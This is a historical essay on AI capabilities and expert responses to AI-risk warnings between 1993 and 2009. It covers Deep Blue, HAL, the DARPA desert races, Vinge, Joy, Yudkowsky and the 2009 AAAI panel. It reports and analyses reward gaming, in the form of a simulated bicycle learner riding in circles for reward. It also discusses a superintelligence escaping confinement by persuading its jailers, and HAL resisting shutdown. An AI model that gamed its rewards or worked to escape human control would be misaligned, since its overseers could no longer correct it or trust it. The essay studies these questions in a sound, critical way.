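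The method depends on features of chess that most tasks lack. The program can list every legal move, both players can see the whole board, and the rules settle who has won. A conversation has no list of legal replies, and no formula can score how good a reply is. The method worked poorly even in Go, another board game, because a typical position offers about 250 moves and nobody knew how to write a formula that judged positions well. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the best Go programs a 29-stone head start and still won.

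Campbell had hoped the techniques would help with chemical modelling and economic forecasting. The general-purpose part of the machine, a standard IBM supercomputer, could do such work, but the chess chips could not. John McCarthy, who named the field of AI, complained in *Science* in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004), in *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, also credited most of the progress to faster hardware rather than to anything that deserved to be called artificial intelligence.

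### How people read the result

Kasparov had treated chess as a test of general intelligence. In 1989 he said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books and write the best plays, which he considered impossible. The press also treated his matches as a test of more than chess. Campbell recalls that *Time* called Kasparov's loss of a single game in 1996 "species-defining", and *Newsweek*'s cover billed the 1997 match as "The Brain's Last Stand".

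The columnist Charles Krauthammer gave the most alarmed reading of the 1997 match, in a *Weekly Standard* article titled "Be Afraid". He was struck by the second game, in which Deep Blue played with a patience that looked like understanding. He argued that if enough calculation could produce that, nobody could be sure what more would produce. A later study of *New York Times* coverage found more optimism than pessimism about AI in these years, so his alarm was not typical of the press.

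Others replied that the machine was not intelligent at all. The computer scientist David Gelernter wrote in *Time* that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. After the 1996 game Douglas Hofstadter, who had written a famous book on minds and machines, said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. IBM itself said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. According to *American Heritage*, most people eventually agreed and saw the match as proof that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculations.

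Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, disagreed in *The New York Times*. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thought about chess was like denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap its wings. He admitted that the machine knew nothing except chess.

The public could thus learn of a success without changing its opinion of AI, because after the match people saw chess as arithmetic rather than a mark of intelligence. Martha Pollack, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, complained that as soon as her field solved a problem, people saw the solution as just another computer system. They were partly right about Deep Blue, whose method could not do much else. But people who reclassify every success this way will always conclude that AI has achieved nothing.

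### Speech, sight and movement

Speech recognition worked well when people spoke carefully about a limited subject, but much less well on ordinary talk. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who sold such systems, reported in Stork's collection that research programs got about 97% of words right in business English. In an American government test in March 2000, the best system for transcribing telephone conversations, from the University of Cambridge, got 25.4% of the words wrong. Richard Lippmann of MIT estimated in 1997 that people listening to similar recordings got about 4% wrong.

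Computer vision was weaker still. In 2004 Fei-Fei Li, Rob Fergus and Pietro Perona published a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object, such as pianos and starfish. Most pictures showed a single object near the centre. Their program learned from only a few examples of each kind and named fewer than one in five objects correctly, compared with about one in a hundred by guessing. Within a year or so, other researchers' programs were naming about half correctly.

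Conversation programs competed each year for the Loebner Prize, which the businessman Hugh Loebner had set up. Judges exchanged typed messages with programs and with hidden people, then tried to tell which were which. In the first contest, in 1991, three judges mistook a Shakespeare expert for a computer, one of them because she knew too much. ALICE, which won in 2000, 2001 and 2004, compared each message with tens of thousands of stored patterns and returned the reply its author had written for the matching pattern. No program won the larger prizes Loebner had reserved for a truly convincing machine. Marvin Minsky thought the contest so useless that in 1995 he offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to stop it.

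The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that iRobot began selling in September 2002 for about $200, was the first robot to reach large numbers of homes. The early models cleaned in spirals, followed walls, and changed direction when they hit something. They eventually covered most of a floor this way, without mapping the room. iRobot had sold a million by late 2004. The film *I, Robot*, released that year, showed a future in which every household had a robot butler.

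In March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. Fifteen vehicles qualified, and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered a little over seven miles before it ran off a bend and got stuck. *Popular Science* called the event a "Debacle in the Desert".

DARPA held the race again on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles and with a prize of $2 million. Five of the 23 vehicles finished, and all but one went further than the previous year's leader. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. It measured the ground ahead with lasers and used a camera to see further. It learned which ground was safe to cross partly from examples of human driving, rather than entirely from hand-written rules. The task was still narrow, because DARPA gave each team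 a file of nearly 3,000 points along the route and the cars did not have to deal with pedestrians or ordinary traffic.

### Looking for HAL

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL becomes operational on 12 January 1997. Garfinkel (1997) marked the date in the *Wired* article *2001 Double Take* by asking whether anyone had seen HAL. HAL is a useful standard of comparison because Kubrick and Clarke consulted scientists about what a computer might be able to do by 2001.

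| Ability | HAL in the film | Working systems by 2001 | Did it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech | Follows relaxed conversation | Good dictation, poor transcription of conversation | Partly |
| Understanding language | Discusses any subject | Commands and questions on narrow subjects | No |
| Lip-reading | Reads a silent conversation through a window | Helps a microphone in a noisy room | No |
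| Chess | Beats an astronaut easily | Beats the world champion | Yes |
| Planning | Sets its own goals and plots against the crew | Schedules tasks in a limited, well-described setting | Partly |
| Ship control | Runs a crewed ship on a voyage to Jupiter | Ran an uncrewed probe for short periods | Partly |

Kurzweil tested the first of these by playing some of the film's soundtrack to his company's dictation program. It recognised Dave's short replies, such as "Sure" and "No, not at all", and picked out HAL's name each time Dave repeated it with growing desperation. Kurzweil concluded that, apart from the program's need for pauses between words, "we've already created HAL!" That conclusion was generous, because he had chosen a handful of short phrases and trained the program on two of them beforehand. He also admitted that if someone said "Open the pod bay doors", the system would probably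 answer that it had not understood the command.

Stork himself built lip-reading systems that combined sound with images of the mouth, and in noisy rooms they did better than systems that used sound alone. Without sound they were far worse than HAL, although Stork told a reporter in *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality* that no computer read lips better than his. Clarke had considered HAL's lip-reading the only scene technically implausible for 2001.

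HAL and Deep Blue could both play chess, but HAL played it like a person. Kubrick took the moves from a game between two little-known players in Hamburg in 1913. Campbell noticed that HAL sets a trap with a slightly inferior move, apparently because it expects this particular opponent to fall for it. Deep Blue would not have set that trap, because it chose every move as if its opponent would play perfectly.

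Stork contradicts himself on planning. He first reports that HAL was not particularly good at planning and that real systems were no better, then lists planning among the abilities in which computers had matched or passed HAL. Both statements are defensible if the second applies only to problems a programmer can fully describe in advance.

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe about 60 million miles from Earth. Engineers gave it goals instead of step-by-step commands. It worked out a schedule, carried it out, and diagnosed faults that the engineers had simulated, including a thruster stuck shut. On the second day a programming error made two of its processes wait for each other indefinitely, and it failed to turn off the engine on time. The engineers noticed, stopped the program, and completed the test a few days later. The crew in *2001: A Space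 Odyssey* have more difficulty switching off HAL, their ship's computer, because it knows what they are planning.

Nearly all the missing abilities depended on common sense. Deseret News' *Man's computer odyssey is still light years from HAL* (1996) reported that Roger Schank, who had once expected a HAL by 2001, now saw Stork's book as an obituary for the dream of a humanlike machine. Minsky thought researchers had abandoned the problem too early. In a 2001 talk to game developers, he said there was still no HAL because common-sense reasoning had hardly advanced since the mid-1970s, as researchers preferred fashionable methods such as neural networks. That year he was trying to gather about 20 people who worked on common-sense reasoning, but he said in *Machines Must Use Their Common Sense* that he couldn't find that many.

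In *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, Minsky (2008) was still making the complaint seven years later, and claimed that no program could tell a dog from a cat. Later that year Philippe Golle, a computer security researcher, published a program that told them apart in 83% of photographs. Neural networks, one of the methods Minsky had criticised, eventually did it almost perfectly.

According to Stork, *2001* deeply influenced nearly everyone who wrote for *HAL's Legacy* when it came out, but it had not taught them to fear computers. He says the lip-reading scene led him to his own research. In his introduction he goes through HAL's abilities one by one, treating them as targets. He asks who should be punished for the murders and whether it was wrong to disconnect HAL without a trial, but not how engineers might keep a real HAL from killing people.

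### From weak machines to no danger

Each of these failures could support a reassuring conclusion. Films had linked the danger to machines that could talk, see and walk, which real machines did badly. When Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in 2000 that robots might one day displace humanity, a reader could compare his warning with a chatbot or a dictation program and see no connection. Because no machine like HAL existed, people could also attribute the fear of HAL to audiences' anxieties rather than to a real danger. At the end of 2001 the science fiction writer Mark Shainblum told IT World Canada that HAL was little more than a mirror of the 1960s audience's discomfort with the dehumanising influence of computers. He may have been right about the film's first viewers, but their discomfort with computers does not show that the fear was unjustified.

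Deep Blue could only choose chess moves, so it could not have harmed anyone. According to an essay in Skeptic a few years later, even AI's most ardent advocates admitted that the search for human-level intelligence had so far been "a total failure". After five decades of missed forecasts, it was reasonable to expect the next decade to be much the same.

But people could not even predict the timing of progress from how weak machines were, because they misjudged which tasks would be hard. Stork expected that describing an arbitrary scene in words would be one of the last things computers learned to do well, but programs were writing passable captions for photographs by 2015. Campbell wrote that strong chess players would always have a chance against a computer that could not reason, and within months his own machine had beaten the strongest of them. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut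 told *The New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go, but it took 19 years. Driverless vehicles also improved quickly in the 19 months between the two desert races. Wolfram (1997), in *HAL Isn't Here?*, went further and told an audience celebrating HAL's birthday that the lack of a HAL was "basically just an accident". No one could prove either this or the opposing view that HAL was missing because such a machine was impossible.

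The machines' weakness was even less informative about how stronger ones would behave. A Roomba does not resist being switched off, but it cannot recognize that anyone can switch it off. Engineers therefore cannot use its behaviour to predict what a machine would do if it understood this and had a task to finish. They can learn from a weak system's mistakes, but its harmlessness is not evidence of safety when it lacks the means to do harm.

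The argument that Deep Blue had no mind has a similar flaw. Gelernter was probably right that the machine had no wants or fears, but it still beat the best player in the world. If a machine needs no inner life to outplay a person, it might not need one to outmanoeuvre a person either, so its lack of a mind is no protection. A machine without a mind could not hate people, as many film machines seem to, but Wiener's war-game machine would need no feelings to destroy the country it was defending.

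Small examples of Wiener's problem were already turning up in laboratories. In 1998 two Danish physicists, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, published a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. In one version they rewarded it for moving closer to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap. The error did no harm in a simulation, and they corrected the reward and continued.

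A sceptic could accept all of this and still decline to work on the problem. Nobody in 1998 knew how a human-level machine would be built, so any safety method designed for one might have proved useless, and the same money could have gone to fixing faults in software that hospitals and banks were already using. The weakness of the machines supports this argument for waiting, but the argument leaves open whether the danger is real, and anyone who relied on it would have had reason to reconsider whenever the machines improved.

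## How researchers answered warnings about AI, 1993 to 2009

A few people argued in print that far more capable machines might arrive within a generation and escape human control, at a time when real machines were getting stuck in deserts and mishearing telephone calls. Vernor Vinge, Bill Joy and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known warnings, and none of them held a post in academic AI. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, Joy designed computer systems, and Yudkowsky was self-taught. Among the people they drew on, the main academic AI researcher was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected robots to succeed humanity and welcomed it.

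### Vinge's forecast

Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He adopted I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and called the moment of runaway change "the Singularity" because the usual ways of predicting the future would stop working there. A friend had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been promising such things for thirty years, so he gave dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

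Vinge's forecast rested mainly on hardware. He reported a 1992 workshop at which most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single nerve cells do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the best computers might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge accepted that, if so, the Singularity might never come. He said less about software, except that he expected many false starts. This was a large gap in the forecast, since Deep Blue's extra speed later improved only its chess.

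Vinge's argument about control does not depend on the dates. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping a superhuman machine safe by confining it or by building rules into it. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would feel like about half a minute to the jailers. Vinge expected that within a few such years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. He thought built-in rules would fail because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and commercial competitors would build one without them. He thought a legal ban would only ensure that somebody else built the machine first.

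The prisoner story assumes that the machine wants to escape and that thinking fast is enough to outwit a jailer. A fast thinker who knows little about the jailer might still fail. The argument about competition is stronger because it concerns only how companies and governments behave.

Nine of the thirty entries in Vinge's list of sources are works of fiction, two of them his own. He thought science fiction writers might have been the first to feel the Singularity, because those who tried to extrapolate technology carefully found they could no longer see past the near future. The limits of writers' imaginations are not evidence of what engineers will build. Vinge cites Greg Bear's "Blood Music" to illustrate change within hours and Frank Herbert's *Dune* for a law against thinking machines, but his arguments don't depend on these stories.

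Vinge also predicted that critics of machine intelligence would have "good press" for a while, because it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before the hardware matched the brain. He imagined the researchers responsible for the breakthrough protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic". If progress came that suddenly, people could not see it coming from the weak machines that preceded it. This also made the forecast hard to test, because machines in 1993 would have been weak whether Vinge was right or wrong.

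### Joy's change of mind

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the subject to a much larger audience through the magazine *Wired*. Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems and written software that much of the internet ran on. He traced his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, when Ray Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or fuse with them.

Joy's essay covers genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics. He worried that all three could produce things that copy themselves, so that a single engineered organism or robot might become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Their makers also wouldn't need the rare materials or large factories that nuclear weapons require, so a small group or one deranged person might cause a catastrophe. Joy expected the computers of 2030 to be a million times as powerful as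 the personal computers of 2000. This roughly matches Moore's law if computing power doubles every eighteen months, because twenty doublings in thirty years multiply it by about a million. Like Vinge, he moved quickly from predicting computing power to predicting intelligence. He then called it "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a species of them.

The passage that troubled Joy most describes people losing control to machines that never rebel. People let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated for anyone to run unaided and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski a criminal and a Luddite but insisted that "simply saying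 this does not dismiss his argument".

Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up research too dangerous to pursue. He pointed out that the United States had abandoned biological weapons on its own initiative and that an international convention had followed in 1972. That precedent partly answers Vinge's claim that bans are futile. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, and few companies had ever had a commercial interest in biological weapons. Joy admitted that inspectors would have to check commercial research on an unprecedented scale.

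The essay is also a rare first-hand account of why an engineer had not worried before, and it names both of the suspected causes, the stories and the weak machines. Joy had always felt that sentient robots belonged to science fiction. In his experience, software was so fragile, and its ability to think "so clearly absent", that intelligent machines seemed very far in the future. He also asked himself why the Borg, the half-robotic villains of *Star Trek*, had not made him more concerned, and answered that people who live with constant breakthroughs get used to accepting whatever is new.

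Something similar had happened to him with nanotechnology. He raised its ethical problems at a conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that it might not work, or not soon, and he turned to other projects. When he reread Drexler's book on the subject ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. He had gone from judging the danger distant to forgetting about it, without any further argument. This is one man's recollection in an essay meant to persuade, and it does not show how common the experience was or what he would have thought if he had never read a robot story.

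Fiction also helped him think. While he was worrying about Kurzweil's book, he remembered Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a grieving molecular biologist releases an engineered disease. He used its title to name what he most feared from genetic engineering.

### Brown and Duguid's answer

Brown and Duguid (2000) replied to Joy within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and ran its Palo Alto research centre, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They accused Joy of tunnel vision, saying he followed the technology and left out everyone who might steer or stop it.

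Brown and Duguid's main comparison was with nuclear power. In the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a small reactor in every home, and pessimists predicted an apocalypse. Neither happened, because protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbours drastically slowed the industry. Genetically modified food had looked equally unstoppable until consumers boycotted it and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid also thought that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", taking the first step on a path and treating the rest as trivial. This criticism fits Joy, who moves quickly from an intelligent robot to a robot species.

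Brown and Duguid's argument that society restrains technology would apply to powerful machines as well as weak ones, so it does not depend on the gap between fictional danger and real capability. Its weakness is that several of the restraints on nuclear power came after accidents. Brown and Duguid themselves name the neighbours of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island among the people who restrained it. Joy had argued that people could not risk even one accident with something that copies itself. If he was right, a society that learns from its disasters would learn too late. Brown and Duguid's argument is stronger if the first accidents are small, as they usually are with new technology.

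Brown and Duguid also pointed to the limits of existing technology. Programs that searched and negotiated on the internet lacked judgement and initiative. Robots could not chat like C-3PO in *Star Wars*, and they could not "learn in any significant way", which put common sense out of reach for a long time. Despite successes such as the chess machine Deep Blue, which they misnamed "Big Blue", computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old child. They called worries about robotics "premature", a claim about timing that the evidence supports.

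Brown and Duguid also predicted that the real trouble with robots would be that badly designed ones were frustrating to use, not "Terminator-like fantasies of robot armies that lay waste to human society". Joy's essay mentions the Borg but not the Terminator, and the Kaczynski passage describes no armies. Brown and Duguid replaced part of Joy's argument with a film plot that was easier to reject. But this was one phrase near the end of a reasoned reply, which would lose very little without it.

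Brown and Duguid ended by thanking Joy. They thought that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped people prevent the catastrophes they predicted by warning about them. If they were right, society restrains a technology partly because someone has warned about it, so their answer to Joy is not a reason to ignore the next warning.

Other responses were less careful. People told Joy that his worries were "old hat" and that universities were full of bioethicists who studied such things. These replies dismissed his warning because it was familiar, whether or not anyone had answered it. Journalists also made the comparison with films. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, covered Joy's warning for a New Jersey newspaper under the heading "Star Trek or Terminator?" A blogger later wrote of Joy in *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) that "the poor guy took a terrible beating for stating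 the obvious".

### Yudkowsky and friendly AI

Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, when he was about 20. He had first wanted to bring about superhuman AI as fast as possible, but he came to think that it would not be benevolent unless its designers knew how to make it so. He called this problem "friendly AI".

Yudkowsky's long paper *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) begins by rejecting the idea that robots would naturally rebel. People resent domination and seek power, he argued, because those traits helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. A designed mind would have them only if somebody put them in, deliberately or by mistake. This agrees with Arthur Samuel's 1960 reply to Wiener that a machine has no will of its own, but Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that a machine without human vices would also lack human decency,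 and would pursue whatever goal it had without noticing that the goal was wrong.

He therefore proposed that the machine should treat the goal its programmers typed in as evidence of what they were trying to describe, rather than as final. It would then treat their corrections as better information, not as obstacles. The idea leaves much unsolved, including how the machine could tell a genuine correction from a programmer's mistake, but it was an attempt at an engineering solution to Wiener's problem of a machine that follows instructions literally.

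In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky told a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It performed perfectly in testing and then failed in use, because all the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise clouds. Nobody has found a reliable record of the incident, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. It illustrates his fear that a machine could behave well until circumstances changed, because it had never learned what its makers meant.

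Few academic researchers replied in print. Yudkowsky published mostly on the internet and through his own institute, and he had no system to demonstrate. In a mailing list exchange in October 2005, he wrote that his work was just getting started and that most of the problems he cared about could not be solved in existing formal frameworks "even with unbounded computing power". In *Any progress towards AI at all?*, pharos (2005) answered with a news report about the robot cars that had just crossed the desert. The report described real progress, but not on the problems Yudkowsky had raised.

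### Avoiding the words "artificial intelligence"

In *The New York Times* of 14 October 2005, John Markoff described AI as a field that had "overpromised and underdelivered" for decades. He reported that during the AI winter, some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being seen as "wild-eyed dreamers".

*Between the Booms*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that company groups that had once won money and respect by calling their work AI could no longer expect either, and some continued under other names. The expert systems of the 1980s returned in the 1990s as "business logic". Researchers who revived neural networks were more likely to call their subject machine learning than AI. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Universities changed more slowly, and *Between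 the Booms* found no sign that AI courses had disappeared.

Researchers also narrowed their aims. Rodney Brooks, who later ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company behind the Roomba, complained of "a retreat into specialized subproblems" and said nobody talked any more about reproducing the full range of human intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker told MIT News in *Rethinking artificial intelligence* that since the 1980s people had concentrated on getting software to market, whether or not it taught them anything about the mind.

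A researcher who avoided the words "artificial intelligence" in a grant application was unlikely to discuss in public what an ultraintelligent machine might do. *AI winter*, an encyclopedia article, describes an AI winter as a chain reaction that starts with pessimism among researchers and spreads to the press. Researchers who had been through one had reason not to raise expectations again, even by warning about AI.

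The field's broken promises are enough to explain the change of label, just as they are enough to explain the AI winters. The evidence does not show that familiarity with HAL made researchers more afraid of looking like dreamers, though it might have. The labels they chose also don't show what they believed privately, since some who called their work "pattern recognition" may have worried about human-level machines without saying so.

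Some researchers did discuss what success in AI might bring. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which soon became the standard university textbook, has a short section near the end headed "What if we do succeed?" They adapted the question from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young man unsettles a panel of literary theorists by asking what would follow if they were right. Russell and Norvig observed that the question could confuse AI researchers just as much. The book treats intelligent machines as agents, the most advanced of which choose the action that should score highest on a measure their designers supply. In these terms, Wiener's problem of the badly stated purpose is a badly chosen measure. The section reached no firm conclusion, but it introduced students all over the world to the question during the AI winter.

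By 2005 researchers were talking about an AI spring. News that Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, had founded a company to pursue human-level AI prompted the essay in Skeptic that called the search for it a failure. After the desert race Moravec told Markoff, in a passage reproduced in *Behind artificial intelligence* (2005), that many informed observers had expected such problems to stay unsolved "for many decades yet", and that now everyone knew differently. Moravec was a longtime optimist with a point to prove. If he was right about his colleagues, they had based their estimate on decades of poor results and revised it when the results improved, as they should have.

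### The fallacy of fictional evidence

Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that when he brought up AI, more than half the time people first said he must mean something like *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this mistake "generalising from fictional evidence". *Generalization from fictional evidence*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented for a story, and dates the name to a talk he gave in 2003.

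Three films about murderous robots are not a sample of real robots, because screenwriters made the robots up and chose details that would hold an audience. The films therefore don't support predictions about real robots in the way that seeing three zebras makes it reasonable to expect stripes on a fourth. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's example of the distortion this causes. Humanity might well be more likely to die out suddenly than to win a heroic war against robots, but nobody would enjoy watching a film about sudden extinction.

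Correcting for a taste for drama would not be enough, because a novelist has to pick one outcome, down to whether the hero is carrying a sword or a crowbar. A forecaster can spread confidence over many possible outcomes or say "I don't know". Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true, since every detail has to be right.

Yudkowsky made the same point in terms of information. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so picking out a single outcome from 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones takes 100 bits. After 98 bits, four candidates remain, and two more bits identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to narrow the possibilities to four. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put people into pods, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that step and is discussing one possibility because it appeared in a film. The numbers are illustrative,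 since nobody can count possible futures.

He thought viewers treated a film's plot more like something that had happened on another planet, and asked whether it would happen again here. They did not believe the films, he argued, pointing out that nobody who had seen *Terminator 2* hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997. He caught himself making the same mistake. When someone cited a character in one of Vinge's novels as evidence about brain implants, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised they were arguing about a fictional person.

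This account draws on two findings from psychology. *Cognitive biases*, his earlier paper on how people misjudge global risks, starts with availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people think more English words begin with R than have it as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter, but the reverse is true. Films likewise supply easily recalled examples of hostile robots.

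The other finding is anchoring. In an experiment in the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 among those who saw 10, and 45 among those who saw 65. People knew the wheel was irrelevant, but they started from its number and didn't adjust far enough. Other experimenters have repeated the result with numbers many times. Yudkowsky himself extended it to films, arguing that someone who starts from the Terminator may imagine only a slightly more realistic version of it, instead of thinking afresh about what kinds of machine are possible. He had no experiment that tested this. Some of the research he also cited, on priming by single words, has since failed to replicate.

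The same reasoning applies to people who reject a claim because it appears in a film. In Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds on a claim by the ratio

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

If Hollywood would have made a film about machines killing people whether or not such machines were possible, the film's existence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The existence of *The Terminator* is therefore no reason to fear AI or to feel safe. A researcher who stops listening to a warning because it brings the film to mind is basing a judgment on the film just as much as a frightened viewer is. Yudkowsky made the general point in another essay that year, "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence".

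There are two fair objections. The first is that some stories do contain evidence, because their writers consulted an expert. Willis Ware told the *WarGames* writers that the film's break-in was plausible, although the evidence was his opinion and not the film. The second is that stories can widen the imagination. In the discussion under the essay, someone argued that people who read no science fiction tend to picture the future as the present with jetpacks, since they have never had to consider a hundred different versions of it. Another participant had lectured on the possibility of self-replicating killing machines in space and mentioned the science fiction they came from. He thought some listeners took the danger less seriously as a result, while they stayed concerned about more ordinary catastrophes. This is only one speaker's impression of his own audience, but it is some evidence that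 association with fiction can discredit a warning.

Yudkowsky later faced the same charge. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for relying on parables and devoting one of its three parts to a story about a fictional AI called Sable. An author may use a story to explain an argument without offering it as proof. But by the reasoning of Yudkowsky's own essay, readers who are more convinced after reading Sable's story should check whether the argument or the plot persuaded them.

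### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up the field's first organised response to these warnings in 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He chaired the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its terms of reference cited Good on the intelligence explosion, Vinge on the Singularity, films about machines that escape control, and Asimov's Laws. The members' task was to sort out "the myths and potential realities" in people's anxieties about AI.

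AAAI lists 25 panellists, including the two chairs. Sebastian Thrun had led the team behind Stanley, the car that won the desert race, and Manuela Veloso and Peter Stone had built some of the best robot football teams. Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell were among the most senior figures in the field, and Margaret Boden had written about the philosophy of AI since the 1970s. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who would later argue publicly against fears of superintelligence, were also on the panel. Vinge, Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and Yudkowsky were not there to defend their case, which the panel knew through their writings, if at all.

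The members discussed the subject by email and telephone for several months, then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, welcomed the association with responsible science but wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had paused their research because they had suddenly gained the power to alter genes, whereas AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its researchers found "somewhat disappointing".

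The first of the panel's three subgroups, led by David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, dealt with the pace of progress and with control. It started with concerns "expressed by lay people" and popularised by science fiction for decades. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the public, novelists and futurists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the more ordinary problems of using AI. They named Kurzweil as the leading utopian and traced the fear of intelligent machines to popular novels and movies.

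The interim report of August 2009 does not name Good or Vinge, though the terms of reference had cited both, and it does not name Turing or Wiener. A reader would not learn from it that mathematicians had argued that people could lose control of machines. The omission may only be the result of condensing months of discussion into a few pages. But the report still presented a scientific argument as a popular anxiety, in the official summary from the people best placed to assess that argument. This is among the clearest signs in this period that fiction affected how experts described the warnings.

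Horvitz and Selman recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup recommended telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", and turning attention to shorter-term problems. Yet the panellists also agreed on the value of more research into understanding and verifying the whole range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Wiener had wanted something similar. A researcher could support such research without believing in superhuman machines, because hospitals and airlines also need to know what their software might do.

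The second subgroup, under Milind Tambe, looked at nearer-term problems. It favoured using AI to protect privacy, making machines better at explaining their reasoning, and smoothing the handover between automatic and human control. Its members knew of no criminals or hostile governments using AI, but they could imagine malicious software that gathered information about its victims over a long time and then acted in secret, and they wanted defensive research to begin before there was evidence of such attacks. The third, under David Waltz, considered who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake, and how people would respond to machines that displayed emotions they did not have.

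The panel thus recommended work on forms of computer crime that had not yet appeared. For superhuman machines it recommended reassuring the public, although some members also wanted research to define an intelligence explosion properly and estimate its likelihood. The difference is defensible, since it was easy to see how existing viruses might improve, but nobody could describe the path to an ultraintelligent machine. Still, it is odd to advise telling the public that an intelligence explosion is unlikely while some panel members are asking for it to be defined.

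The report mentions a rationale for the scientists' comfort but doesn't explain it. The closest it comes is the remark about disappointing progress, which concerns when such machines might arrive, not whether people could control them. The panellists had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so their scepticism was not dismissal in the sense used here, but nobody outside the panel could check the reasoning behind it. The chairs called their account interim, and AAAI's page on the panel links to it and to slides from a conference briefing, but not to a final report.

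Individual researchers gave reasons elsewhere for doubting the warnings. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought it would be so hard to make a machine reasonably intelligent that making it friendly would be easy by comparison. He may have been right that intelligence would be hard, but that doesn't show that friendliness would be easier. Horvitz told an interviewer that expecting a virtual receptionist to turn into something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747 on its own. The Wright brothers tested their ideas with a kite in 1899, and the first 747 flew seventy years later, but thousands of engineers had to build the aircraft in between. Horvitz added that he had "mixed feelings" about the Singularity.

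Newspaper readers got a different impression of the panel. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a *New York Times* report headed "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" and a *New Scientist* report about the worst that could happen. The *Times* report, again by Markoff, quoted Tom Mitchell, who had arrived thinking that Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. The meeting made him want to speak out, above all about the vast amounts of data that companies and governments were collecting on people's lives.

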